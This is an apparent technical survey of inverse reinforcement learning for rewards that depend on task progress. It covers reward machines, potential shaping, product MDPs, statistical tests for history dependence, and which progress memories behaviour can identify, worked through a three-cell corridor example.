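# Identifying Reward Functions That Depend on Task Progress

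## Rewards that depend on task progress

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent, such as an animal, a person or a robot, wants from the actions it chooses. It looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each move, under which those choices make sense. Most methods assume that the reward depends only on the agent's current state, its action and perhaps the next state. In many tasks, the reward also depends on which stages the agent has completed. For example, a courier delivering coffee earns a reward at the office only if it has already picked up the coffee, and on a patrol through four rooms in a fixed order, the last room counts only after the other three.

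The agent tracks its own progress, but the observer usually cannot see that record and has to infer it along with the reward. One remedy is to add a small memory of progress to the state, so that the reward depends only on the enlarged state and the usual methods apply again. Whether this removes the well-known ambiguity of IRL depends on whether the observer is trying to recover the memory or the reward values.

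### Decision processes and soft-optimal agents

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of each next state s′, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s,a,s′) for each transition, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in three steps counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73, now.

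The classical agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that such an agent typically takes a single action in each state, and that its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. A small change in the reward may have no effect or may change the action entirely. An observer therefore learns which action is best but almost nothing about how much better it is than the alternatives.

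For this reason much of the theory assumes an agent that also gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. It maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the action probabilities, largest when all actions are equally likely, and λ > 0 sets the weight of the bonus. This objective has exactly one maximiser, the soft-optimal policy:

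π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ).

Here Q(s,a) is the expected immediate reward of action a plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The value of a state is V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ). Every action has positive probability. Raising λ makes the action probabilities more even, and as λ approaches zero, the model reduces to the classical agent.

Taking logarithms shows what the observer gains:

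λ [ log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

Under soft optimality, we can infer from the action frequencies how much higher Q is for one action than for another, but not how Q divides into immediate reward and expected future value. Cao and colleagues consider separating these two parts the basic difficulty of IRL. Soft optimality is also an assumption about the agent, and a strong one if the agent is an animal or a person.

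### Identifying a reward

The observer faces two difficulties that are easy to confuse. The first is statistical, since the observer has to estimate π from a limited record. If the agent keeps returning to every state, counting solves this in the long run, because the share of visits to s on which the agent chose a converges to π(a|s). The second, identifiability, remains even when π is known exactly. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the stated kind would determine it, usually up to a stated class of equivalents.

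Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example of a question that more of the same data cannot settle, though their subject is models of the environment, not rewards. A freight planner avoids a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery on it. Two models differ on whether lateness persists into the next period. They make the same predictions for every shipment the planner's rule allows, so no number of these records could distinguish them. A single shipment sent just after a late delivery would test whether lateness persists.

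Rewards suffer from the same trouble in a severe form. With a classical agent, a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour at all. A soft-optimal agent facing a constant reward would choose uniformly at random, so that degenerate explanation drops out as soon as the observed choices are uneven. A more stubborn ambiguity stays, and its origin is a result that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. Take any function φ that assigns a number to each state, the potential, and replace the reward by

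r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

This change, called potential shaping, does not alter the optimal policies. Along any trajectory, the added terms are γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀), then γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)), and so on, and everything cancels except −φ(s₀). Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking. The soft-optimal policy is also unchanged, because the entropy bonus does not depend on the reward.

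Suppose γ = 0.9 and φ is 1 in a single state x and 0 elsewhere. Entering x then adds 0.9 to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 1, which is worth 0.9 when discounted to the moment of entry. If the agent stays in x, it loses 0.1 per step and then 1 when it leaves, and the discounted loss is still 0.9 however long it stays. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which φ is the same everywhere.

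Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, choose potentials that reward an agent for intermediate progress, which can speed up its learning without changing which behaviour is optimal. The same invariance makes the reward harder for an observer to identify, because all its shaped versions explain the behaviour equally well.

With n states and k actions, a reward on state-action pairs has nk unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies n(k−1) independent values and leaves n numbers undetermined. Cao and colleagues proved that, for a soft-optimal agent in a known environment, the compatible rewards correspond exactly to the choices of a value for each state. Any two compatible rewards differ by a shaping term averaged over next states. For the classical agent, the set of compatible rewards is larger than shaping alone can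 produce. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

Whether such ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. An observer who only wants to imitate the agent in the same environment can use any compatible reward. Predicting what the agent will do in a changed environment is harder. Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under any transition probabilities as long as the reward is defined on the full transition (s,a,s′). But if the observer has averaged the reward over next states, the result depends on the old probabilities, and two rewards that implied the same behaviour under those probabilities may imply different behaviour under new ones.

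### Reward machines

The rewards discussed so far are state-only, meaning they depend only on the current state and action (or transition). *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with the first study of rewards that depend on the agent's whole history. Inferring an arbitrary function of the history is infeasible because there are infinitely many histories and the agent may never repeat one. Reward machines simplify the problem by assuming that only a finite summary of the history matters.

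A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and pays rewards. It has five parts:

- a finite set U of nodes, each standing for a stage of progress;
- an initial node in U;
- a finite set AP of labels, the task-relevant events or properties, such as "key picked up" (the letters stand for "atomic propositions", the usual name in the literature);
- a transition function δᵤ: U × AP → U, which gives the next node for each node and label;
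- an output function δᵣ: U × AP → ℝ, which gives the reward paid on that move.

A labelling function, lab: S → AP, connects the machine to an environment by attaching a label to each state. Here, "state" means a state of the environment, and "node" means a state of the machine.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses this form for the inverse problem. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a more general version, in which several labels can hold at once and each node has a whole reward function over transitions. In their example, an agent must deliver coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine stays in its first node until the agent gets coffee, then moves to a second node, where reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration at either stage ends the task with no reward.

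A reward machine with one node has no memory, and in the general version it expresses exactly the state-only rewards. With more nodes, a machine can express sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions, and more generally any reward that sorts histories into finitely many classes by regular expressions. No reward machine can express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a place, if that number has no upper limit. An observer who fits a reward machine has therefore already made a substantial assumption about the task.

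### Three cells in a row

Three cells in a row, L, M and R, are enough to show the whole construction. The agent can step left or right, and a step into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. Each cell is its own label. The machine has two nodes, u₀ and u₁, and starts in u₀. In u₀, reaching L moves the machine to u₁. In u₁, reaching R gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to u₀. Every other move gives a reward of 0 and leaves the node unchanged. The task is to reach the left end, then the right end, and repeat.

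The reward is not Markov if the state is only the agent's cell. Moving from M to R gives a reward of 1 if the agent has visited L since it was last at R, and 0 otherwise, so the reward cannot be a function of (M, right, R) alone.

The cure is to treat the pair (s,u) of state and node as a single augmented state. The MDP on these pairs is the product MDP. Its transition probabilities are

P′((s′,u′) | (s,u), a) = P(s′|s,a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, lab(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

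and its reward is r′((s,u), a, (s′,u′)) = δᵣ(u, lab(s′)). Neither formula mentions anything before the current pair. The environment supplies the next state, that state's label and the current node fix both the next node and the payment, and the node already holds whatever the past contributes. The reward is therefore Markov on the augmented state, and any method for ordinary MDPs applies there.

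Three cells and two nodes make six pairs, but the agent can occupy only four. Arriving at L always leaves it in u₁, and arriving at R always leaves it in u₀. (The machine reads the label of the starting cell as well, so this holds from the first step.) With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, solving the equations for the soft-optimal policy gives these probabilities:

| Augmented state | Left leads to | Right leads to | Probability of right |
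|---|---|---|---|
| (M, u₀) | (L, u₁) | (R, u₀) | 0.40 |
| (L, u₁) | (L, u₁) | (M, u₁) | 0.55 |
| (M, u₁) | (L, u₁) | (R, u₀), paying 1 | 0.65 |
| (R, u₀) | (M, u₀) | (R, u₀) | 0.47 |

The two rows for M differ only in the reward for stepping right, which is 1 higher in u₁ than in u₀. In both nodes, a step left leads to (L, u₁) and a step right leads to (R, u₀). By the logarithm formula for soft-optimal agents, the log-odds of going right at M must then be higher in u₁ than in u₀ by exactly 1/λ, whatever the discount factor. A state-only reward cannot reproduce this dependence on progress, because it yields one soft-optimal distribution per cell.

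### What the observer sees

The agent acts on π(a|s,u), because it knows its node. The observer sees states and actions, never nodes or rewards. The closest thing to the agent's policy that such data can reveal is the history policy: the probability of each action given the current state and the sequence of labels or states so far. If σ is the sequence of labels up to and including the present one, and δᵤ(σ) stands for the node the machine reaches after reading σ from its initial node, then

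π_h(a|s,σ) = π(a|s, δᵤ(σ)).

Shehab and colleagues call the history policy a prefix tree policy when the history consists of labels. Under the history policy in the three cells, the agent at M moves right with probability 0.65 if it last touched L and 0.40 if it last touched R. An observer can find both probabilities without reference to nodes, by sorting the visits to M by what came before.

Whether the observer also sees labels makes a large practical difference. In the 2025 paper, the labelling function is known, so the observer can translate each visited state into an event. The same three researchers, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, dropped that assumption in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), where the observer has only raw states and must work out which of them count as the same event. Both papers' identifiability analyses assume that the history policy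 is known.

Much other research on learning reward machines assumes that the learner can see the rewards, which makes the problem easier than in IRL, where it can't. Corazza and colleagues, for instance, study an agent that explores an environment, receives rewards that may be noisy, and looks for a small machine consistent with them.

The assumption that the agent knows its own node can also fail. In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a vision-language model produces the labels from images and is sometimes wrong, so the agent keeps a probability distribution over nodes instead of a single node. An observer would then have to infer progress that the agent itself is uncertain about, and the basic theory doesn't cover this case.

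### Memory for the task and memory for the world

Behaviour can depend on the past because a task has stages or, separately, because the agent cannot see the whole state of the world. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes these two causes with an example set in four areas. The agent perceives only which area it is in. It must fetch a key from one room, use it to enter a locked room that contains a toilet, and then go to another room and sit on a sofa. Sitting down gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already reached the toilet, and otherwise ends the episode with no reward.

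The smallest reward machine that predicts these rewards has two nodes, one for before the agent reaches the toilet and one for after. It has no node for the key, because once the agent has reached the toilet, the key makes no difference to the reward. But the agent still needs to remember whether it has the key, because the action "up" in the corridor leads into the locked room only if it does, and the corridor looks the same either way. Wu and colleagues call this a transition dependency, to distinguish it from the reward dependency that the two nodes capture, and they add a second automaton to predict the next observation.

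Murjani and Patel make the same distinction between classes of model. In reward machines, only the reward depends on history, and the environment's dynamics remain Markov. In regular decision processes, the class they study, the dynamics also depend on history.

An observer who records only the area would find that the agent's behaviour in the corridor changes once it has the key, and might wrongly conclude that fetching the key is a rewarded stage of the task. Recording possession of the key as part of the state removes this false stage. If the state also recorded the visit to the toilet, the reward would depend only on the state and no machine would be needed. Whether a reward is "progress-dependent" therefore always depends on the choice of state. The standard setting fixes that choice by assuming that the agent and observer both see the full environment state and that its dynamics are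 Markov, so any memory in the behaviour must come from the reward.

### Two unknowns

Under those assumptions, the observer has to find the progress memory, which consists of the nodes and the transition function, and the reward values in the output function. For the three cells, with two nodes and three labels, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible transition tables, so a computer can check them all. The reward values are six real numbers, one for each combination of node and label, so they can't be found by checking every possibility.

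Shehab and colleagues therefore use different methods to recover the memory and the reward values. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. Each such pair of histories is a negative example, as "L, M" and "R, M" are in the three cells. They turn every negative example into a logical constraint and give these to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for an assignment of true and false values that meets all the constraints. Once they have a memory, they use it to build the product MDP and search for reward values by solving an ordinary IRL problem on the augmented states.

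The two steps also rest on different assumptions. Finding the memory requires only that the agent's action probabilities depend on its state and node. Finding the values also requires that the agent be soft-optimal and that the observer know the transition probabilities. An observer who wrongly assumes soft optimality may therefore recover the right stages but attach the wrong rewards to them.

Each step also has its own ambiguity. Behaviour can at best identify the memory up to policy-equivalence, where two machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal agents follow the same history policy in the given environment. Potential shaping again makes the reward values ambiguous, now on the product MDP, where the potential may depend on both the node and the state.

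## Testing whether behaviour depends on progress

Suppose an observer of the three cells ignores progress and fits a state-only reward. Let the agent at M go left with probability 0.9 in u₀ and 0.1 in u₁. (This agent is less random than the one in the earlier table. With λ at about 0.23 instead of 1, the same machine gives 0.87 and 0.08.) Since a step left from M leads to u₁ and a step right to u₀, the agent changes node between visits to M with probability 0.9, whichever node it is in, and makes half its visits in each. Over all visits, the probability of going left is

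0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The agent strongly prefers one direction at every visit to M, and this preference reverses each time it completes a stage. A state-only reward allows only one action distribution at M, and the best-fitting one is 50–50, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the agent does not care which way it goes. An imitator that tossed a fair coin at M would match the agent's action frequencies exactly, but it would earn the reward on 25% of its visits to M, while the agent earns it on 45%.

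### Why a good fit proves nothing

Comparing predicted with observed action frequencies will not expose the mistake, because some state-only reward fits any set of frequencies perfectly. Take any state-only policy π that gives every action positive probability, and let the reward be

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s),

or simply log π(a|s) when λ = 1. To find the soft-optimal policy for this reward, try the guess that every state has value zero. Then Q(s,a) is just r(s,a), and the value of a state is λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = λ log 1 = 0, as guessed. The equations have only one solution when γ < 1, so this is it. The soft-optimal policy is then proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is π(a|s) itself. Neither the transition probabilities nor the discount factor entered the argument.

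*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this log-policy reward as a stand-in for the true one. The paper proves that if the agent is soft-optimal for a state-only reward, the log-policy reward is a shaped version of that reward and gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment with the same discount factor. The proof requires the agent's reward to be state-only. In the three cells, the log-policy reward computed from pooled data is the same for both moves at M, so the agent's alternation scores no higher than the imitator's coin-tossing, although the agent earns nearly twice as much per visit.

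A reward restricted to a few features chosen by the observer may well fit the behaviour poorly. A poor fit is evidence only against those features, because another state-only reward would still fit.

### What state-only rewards cannot express

State-only rewards can fit any state-only policy, but there are well-known proofs of their limits. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered a designer who wants to convey a task through a reward. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they found tasks that no state-only reward captures. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No state-only reward makes these four better than all other policies.

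A smaller example shows why. Suppose an agent has the same two actions available in each of two states, and alternates between the states whichever action it takes. The designer accepts the two policies that take different actions in the two states and rejects the two that take the same action in both. Under a state-only reward, a policy's value is the sum of one term for its action in the first state and one for its action in the second. Together, the two accepted policies make the same four choices as the two rejected ones, so the two pairs have the same total value. No state-only reward can therefore rank both accepted policies above both rejected ones.

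Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues devised a linear program that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, and ran it on batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share of these sets was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

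These results concern several policies, whereas an observer in IRL usually sees only one. If that policy depends only on the current state and has full support, the log-policy reward explains it, whatever larger task the designer intended.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for when a state-only reward can express preferences over whole histories. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility u. A history-dependent reward then always exists, because the reward for each step can be set to the change in u that the step produces. A state-only reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which requires that putting a transition t in front of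 two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t.

The three cells violate the fifth axiom. For an agent that starts at M, a step to R and a step to L are both worth 0, because it has not yet visited L. If the agent starts at L and steps to M first, the step to R is worth 0.9 and the step to L is still worth 0. The difference between the two steps goes from 0 to 0.9, which is impossible if the first step only multiplies that difference by a factor γ(t).

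*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives only counterexamples for each type of task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three narrower classes: multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) surveys goal representations and lists temporal logic, with the reward machines that often represent it, as more expressive than state-only rewards and still compatible with dynamic programming, the standard way of computing optimal policies. It leaves open which other axioms might connect rewards to goals.

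### A test for history dependence

Under soft optimality, no state-only reward can explain choices that vary with earlier events when the state is the same. If the choices depend only on the state, the log-policy reward explains them perfectly. Behaviour alone therefore provides evidence against the state-only model only if the action still depends on history once the state is known.

Soft optimality is essential here. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) proves that when transitions and rewards are both Markov, a classical agent has at least one optimal policy that depends only on the state. Other optimal policies may depend on the past, because a classical agent that is indifferent between two actions can choose between them by any rule.

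To run the test, choose a state, sort the visits to it by history and count the actions. Let n(h,a) be the number of visits after history h on which the agent chose a, n(h) the total for that history, and p(a) the share of a over all the visits. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

G = 2 Σₕ Σₐ n(h,a) log [ n(h,a) / (n(h) p(a)) ].

G is twice the gain in log-likelihood from giving each history its own action probabilities. If history makes no difference, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (H − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, where H is the number of histories and k the number of actions.

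Suppose the observer records 100 visits to M. On the 50 visits after the agent last touched R, it goes left 45 times and right 5 times. On the 50 after it last touched L, it goes left 5 times and right 45 times. Fitting one distribution to all 100 visits gives a log-likelihood of 100 log 0.5 = −69.3, while fitting a separate distribution to each group gives 90 log 0.9 + 10 log 0.1 = −32.5. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, about 73.6, with one degree of freedom. If the agent's choice did not depend on which it last touched, the statistic would exceed 3.84 one time in twenty and reach 73.6 about once in 10¹⁷ trials.

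The observer has to choose the histories before looking at the actions, because searching many histories for the pair that differs most would produce large values by chance. A later section gives confidence bounds for such a search.

Shi, Wan and colleagues formally test whether the environment's next state and reward depend on the past, not whether the agent's actions do. Their test assumes that the agent acts on the current state alone, which is in doubt here. Their method for choosing a state could still be adapted to actions. It adds earlier time steps to the state one at a time until the test no longer rejects the Markov assumption.

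In the three-cell example, one earlier step is enough to identify the last end the agent touched, because the agent always arrives at M from one of the ends. With two middle cells, M₁ and M₂, the agent can move back and forth between them for any length of time. No fixed number of earlier steps is then certain to include the last end it touched, although two nodes are still enough to record it.

### When behaviour hides the memory

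A small value of G may only mean that the observer has too little data. The more random agent in the earlier table goes right at M with probability 0.65 in u₁ and 0.40 in u₀. With 50 visits per history, splits of 33–17 and 20–30 give G of about 6.9, enough to reject the state-only model at the 1% level. With 20 visits per history, splits of 13–7 and 8–12 have nearly the same proportions but give G of only about 2.5, so the observer would miss the dependence.

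In other cases, no amount of data would help. For example, a robot on a one-way circuit might earn a reward at the end of every second lap. Its reward depends on whether the current lap is odd or even, but the robot has no choice of route and behaves the same way on both.

An agent's behaviour may not reveal that its reward depends on memory, even when the agent has a real choice. Suppose we change the machine in the three-cell example so that reaching either L or R in u₁ gives a reward of 1, but leave the transitions between nodes unchanged. Both moves from M now give 1 in u₁ and 0 in u₀, and lead to the same augmented states as before. Both Q-values are higher by 1 in u₁, so the difference between them is the same in both nodes, and so is the agent's policy. M is the only cell where the agent can be in either node, so its behaviour is state-only even though its reward depends on the node.

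In Shehab and colleagues' terms, this machine is policy-equivalent to a one-node machine. The test can show that the agent's machine is not equivalent to a one-node machine, but finding no difference doesn't show that the reward is independent of progress.

A long task does not necessarily need memory, as Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* when defining HIDE, a set of 15 simulated robot tasks. They call a task hidden-state-dependent if two histories can lead to observations that look the same but require different best actions. A robot told to repeat an operation twice can face this problem, because the scene after the first repetition may look just as it did before. If the operation left a visible trace, the current observation would be enough to choose the next action.

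### Information the observer lacks

The opposite error is to attribute history dependence to progress when it has another cause. One alternative explanation is that the agent acted on information missing from the dataset. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which doctors choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B for the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL may assign B the higher reward and classify a quarter of the decisions as mistakes.

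The method estimates how small a change to the reward would make the recorded actions look optimal. It first fits a single reward, shared by all episodes, to the recorded observations. It then freezes that reward and gives each episode its own adjustments, which raise or lower the reward for particular actions in particular regions of the observation space. A penalty keeps the adjustments few and small, and their average total size is used as the measure of missing information.

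The tests used three navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment, and intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, the method is given only the agent's position, while a hidden variable determines which way the agent turns at certain places. The accuracies below are the percentages of the expert's actions that the fitted policy matches. For navigation, they include only actions at the turning places.

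| Setting | Shared reward only | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden variable | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden variables | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one weak feature hidden | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer, more features hidden | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer, only time recorded | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
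| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak features | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, only time | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The gains in accuracy are weak evidence by themselves, because the method fits each episode's adjustments to that episode's own actions. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It is nearly the same in the two navigation tasks with one hidden variable and more than twice as large in the task with two. In the intensive-care data, adding features that predict little hardly changes the size, while adding all the recorded features reduces it by more than half.

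A size of 5.63 remains even with every feature included. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are near-optimal, so they attribute whatever the record doesn't explain to missing information. Inconsistent doctors or a dependence on earlier treatment could also produce this remainder.

In the second navigation task, missing information can closely resemble progress. One hidden variable fixes both turns, so every agent turns left twice or right twice. A two-node memory with the rule "turn the same way as last time" would predict the second turn as well as the hidden variable does. It could not predict the first turn, because nothing in the record before that turn distinguishes the two groups. Progress is a function of the recorded history, so it can explain differences only between agents whose recorded histories differ.

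In the navigation tasks, missing information of this kind could not explain why one agent goes left from M on one visit and right on the next, because an episode's adjustment at a given position stays the same throughout the episode.

### Telling the causes apart

Pooling records from several demonstrators can produce history dependence even if none of them has any memory. Suppose one demonstrator goes left at M with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the observer mixes their records in equal parts. Touching L requires going left, so a visit to M after touching L probably belongs to the first demonstrator. The chance of going left is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.18 after touching R. With 50 visits per history, G is about 44, far above any usual threshold.

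These demonstrators repeat their last choice at M, while the progress-tracking agent reverses it, so the direction of the effect can help distinguish them. But a different task could reward repetition, so testing each demonstrator separately is safer. An agent that is still learning raises the same problem, because it may act like one demonstrator early on and another later. The observer can split the record by date and check whether the dependence persists within each part.

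A randomised experiment can rule out several of these causes at once. The observer tosses a coin to decide whether the agent starts at L or R, then records its first choice at M. Hidden traits, the demonstrator's identity and the stage of learning cannot influence the coin, so on average they are the same in both groups. If the first choice still depends on the starting cell, the cause must be the history itself or something the history changed. It may have changed an unrecorded part of the environment, like the key in Wu and colleagues' example, in which case the observer would have to record that part and repeat the test.

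Randomisation does not rule out habit as an explanation for the agent's behaviour. In the three cells, an agent that starts at L moves right to reach M, and one that starts at R moves left. An agent with no goal, only a tendency to keep moving in the same direction, would therefore continue right from M if it started at L and left if it started at R, just as the progress-tracking agent does.

The corridor with two middle cells distinguishes the habit from the progress memory. Suppose the agent leaves L, reaches M₂ and turns back to M₁. The habit predicts another step left, because the agent is now moving left. The progress memory predicts a turn to the right, because the last end the agent touched was L.

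An experimenter can also change the reward. Abel and Ho describe reward devaluation, an established test from animal psychology in which the experimenter makes a previously rewarding outcome worthless, for example by moving the water in a maze. If a rat stops going to the old location after minimal training, researchers take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal rather than following a habit. In the three cells, the experimenter could stop giving reward at R and see how soon the alternation ends.

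Changing motives are harder to exclude. An animal may go to one end when thirsty and to the other when hungry, so drinking at one end makes it ready to leave for the other. If thirst grows with time, delaying the animal at M without letting it complete a stage should change its choice, whereas a reward machine's node would stay the same. But a motive that switches exactly when the animal completes a stage is equivalent to a node, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. Models in which motives switch in other ways need their own methods, which a later section compares with reward machines.

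## Which progress memories behaviour can tell apart

If the test in the previous section rejects a state-only policy, the agent's memory must have more than one node. Many candidate memories fit that description, and an observer cannot distinguish some of them using any record of the agent's actions. The observer therefore has to decide what counts as a correct answer before running any algorithm.

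### Policy-equivalence

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, the first version of their paper on known labels, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) accept any reward machine that is policy-equivalent to the agent's. Two machines are policy-equivalent if they give the same history policy in the given environment. The history policy covers only label sequences that the environment can produce and states in which those sequences can end. A machine is minimal if no policy-equivalent machine has fewer nodes.

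Two machines that give the same rewards for the same label sequences are always policy-equivalent. Policy-equivalent machines can still give different rewards, because potential shaping changes the rewards without changing the policy. If both machines have a single node, policy-equivalence is the usual equivalence of rewards in IRL.

The definition compares whole machines, including their rewards. A memory alone is correct if some choice of reward values gives a machine that is policy-equivalent to the agent's.

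No method that uses only behaviour in one environment can do better than this. The probability of any record is the product of the starting probability, the environment's transition probabilities and the agent's action probabilities given the history. These factors are the same for two policy-equivalent machines, so each record has the same probability under both. To choose between them, the observer also needs something like a second environment, a view of the rewards or an assumption about the task.

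### Different actions imply different nodes

Negative examples rely on the lemma that if the agent has different action probabilities in the same state after two histories, those histories lead to different nodes. If they led to the same node, the agent would be in the same augmented state both times, and its policy has only one action distribution for each augmented state.

The lemma becomes stronger when combined with the fact that a reward machine's transitions are deterministic. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), which studies learners that can see their rewards, uses this fact to merge records that begin with the same labels into a single tree, since they must pass through the same nodes for as long as their labels match. Similarly, if two different histories lead to the same node, they still lead to the same node after both are extended with the same labels. So if the agent acts differently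 after the same continuation, the original histories must have led to different nodes, even if the agent acted identically before the continuation.

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) gives an example of such a delayed difference. A robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, and then waits. Two sides and two slots make four cases. The robot waits the same way in all four, but it still needs four memory states because each case requires different actions later.

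The converse of the lemma is false. Two histories can represent different progress even if they lead to equal action probabilities in every state and after every continuation. For example, the machine in the previous section that gave a reward of 1 at either end had two nodes, but its agent behaved as if there were only one.

Behaviour can therefore show that two histories must have different nodes, but it can never show that they must share one, because a machine with a separate node for every recorded history would satisfy every constraint the data impose. Any reason for using fewer nodes must come from outside the behavioural data.

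### Names, untried transitions and surplus nodes

The most harmless ambiguity is in the names of the nodes. With n nodes and a fixed initial node, there are (n − 1)! ways to name the rest. Shehab and colleagues tested their method on a robot that patrols four rooms in order, a task with four nodes. Using histories of up to six labels, they found exactly six compatible memories, all renamings of the true one. In their 2026 paper, where the observer must also infer the labels, the same task has 36 solutions, because there are six ways to name the nodes and, once the label of one cell is fixed, six ways to name the labels.

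Renaming doesn't change any prediction. The 2026 algorithm stops when only renamings are left. Shehab and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than necessary, since the algorithm could stop as soon as all remaining candidates are policy-equivalent.

A more serious ambiguity comes from transitions that the environment never triggers. Exactly two of the 64 possible two-node transition tables for the three cells are compatible with the agent's behaviour. At M, the memory must be in one node if the agent last touched L, and in the other node otherwise. Because the agent can bump into a wall any number of times before returning to M, L must always lead to the first of these nodes, and R to the second. Reading M can then either leave the node unchanged or swap the two nodes.

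The actual machine leaves the node unchanged. The alternative machine starts in node v₀ and switches between v₀ and v₁. With the right rewards, it produces the same history policy as the actual machine.

| Node | On reading L | On reading M | On reading R |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (actual) | to u₁, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 |
| u₁ (actual) | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 | to u₀, pays 1 |
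| v₀ (alternative) | to v₁, pays −1 | to v₁, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 |
| v₁ (alternative) | stays, pays 0 | to v₀, pays 0.9 | to v₀, pays 0 |

When the agent is at M after touching L, the actual machine gives a reward of 0 for a step left and 1 for a step right. The alternative gives −1 and 0, so the advantage of going right is the same. The alternative also gives 0.9 for the earlier step from L to M, which exactly offsets the later reduction of 1 when γ = 0.9. This is potential shaping on the product MDP, with a potential of 1 when the agent is at M after touching L and 0 otherwise.

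The two memories differ on histories such as "L, M, M". At the second M, the actual machine stays in the same node, but the alternative switches nodes. In the three cells, the agent always leaves M on its next step, so this history never occurs.

Surplus nodes add more candidates. Suppose we allow a third node in the three-cell example, but the machine never reaches it. This node can take either of the two non-initial names, and each of its three transitions can lead to any of the three nodes. Each of the two compatible memories therefore has at least 2 × 3³ = 54 three-node versions, not counting those that split a real stage in two.

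### What choosing the smallest machine assumes

To avoid surplus nodes, Shehab and colleagues try memories with one node, then two, and so on, and stop at the first size that fits. Choosing the smallest assumes that the agent's memory makes no distinction that its behaviour in this environment doesn't require. This choice is sensible, but it can remove real stages as well as invented ones. For the robot that earns a reward on every second lap of a one-way circuit, the smallest memory that fits has one node, although the reward depends on two.

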